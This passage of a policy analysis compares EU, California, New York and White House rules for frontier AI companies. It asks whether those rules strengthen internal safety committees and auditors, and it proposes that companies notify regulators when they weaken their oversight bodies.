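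According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after that deadline. The companies may therefore have to widen the auditors' contracts later, and until the standards arrive, each company can largely decide what its auditor examines.

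| Rules | Level they mainly reach | Independence required | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Policy; a little strategy, through resources | A board committee is enough | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Policy; cases, through reports on new models | None for the internal body | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Policy; incidents after they happen | None for the internal body | State authorities |
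| White House accord | Policy; controls on particular models | Independent board committee and outside auditor | None |

### Whether outside rules strengthen an internal body

Outside rules can make overseers harder to ignore. If a committee warns that a launch would break the plan the company published under SB 53, managers who go ahead risk a penalty as well as a dispute with the committee. An auditor who reports to the committee gives it facts that management did not select. A company with no independent safety committee would have to create one to keep its commitments under the accord.

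OpenAI and Anthropic could gain much less from that last requirement, because both could argue that they already comply, OpenAI through its Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic through its directors' safety and risk committee. The requirement would not let either committee stop anything it cannot stop today.

A law that punishes broken promises can also lead companies to promise less. Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, a "watered-down version" of the company's Preparedness Framework. The newer document leaves out the halt on developing Critical models and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to others. It says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older one has outside groups test models and safeguards. The group's analysis suggests that SB 53's penalties apply to the newer document. An oversight body with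 the power to veto weaker rules would therefore need to review both documents.

Reviewers can use even a thin plan to catch a company breaking its commitments. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so. If the group is right, a reviewer with a checklist could have noticed before the launch that the assessments were missing. The committee could easily do this sort of work if it had staff.

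The accord depends even more on the companies' goodwill. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets the terms similarly. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could become a useful check on the companies' own committees if it could see their auditors' reports.

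OpenAI supports replacing state laws on frontier safety with a federal one. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, it has also asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants strict rules that apply nationwide. But if Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with only the accord's terms, without penalties, companies would keep their committees but the committees would no longer have the threat of a fine behind them. California's memorandum would probably survive, since it rests on charity law and OpenAI's consent.

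Legislators could require a company to tell a regulator whenever it narrows its oversight body's mandate, removes a member early or acts against the body's advice. This modest duty could do more for internal overseers than another requirement to have a committee. The company could still make the decision, but a regulator with legal powers would know about it and could ask why. Legislators could model the duty on California's right to notice of changes at OpenAI.
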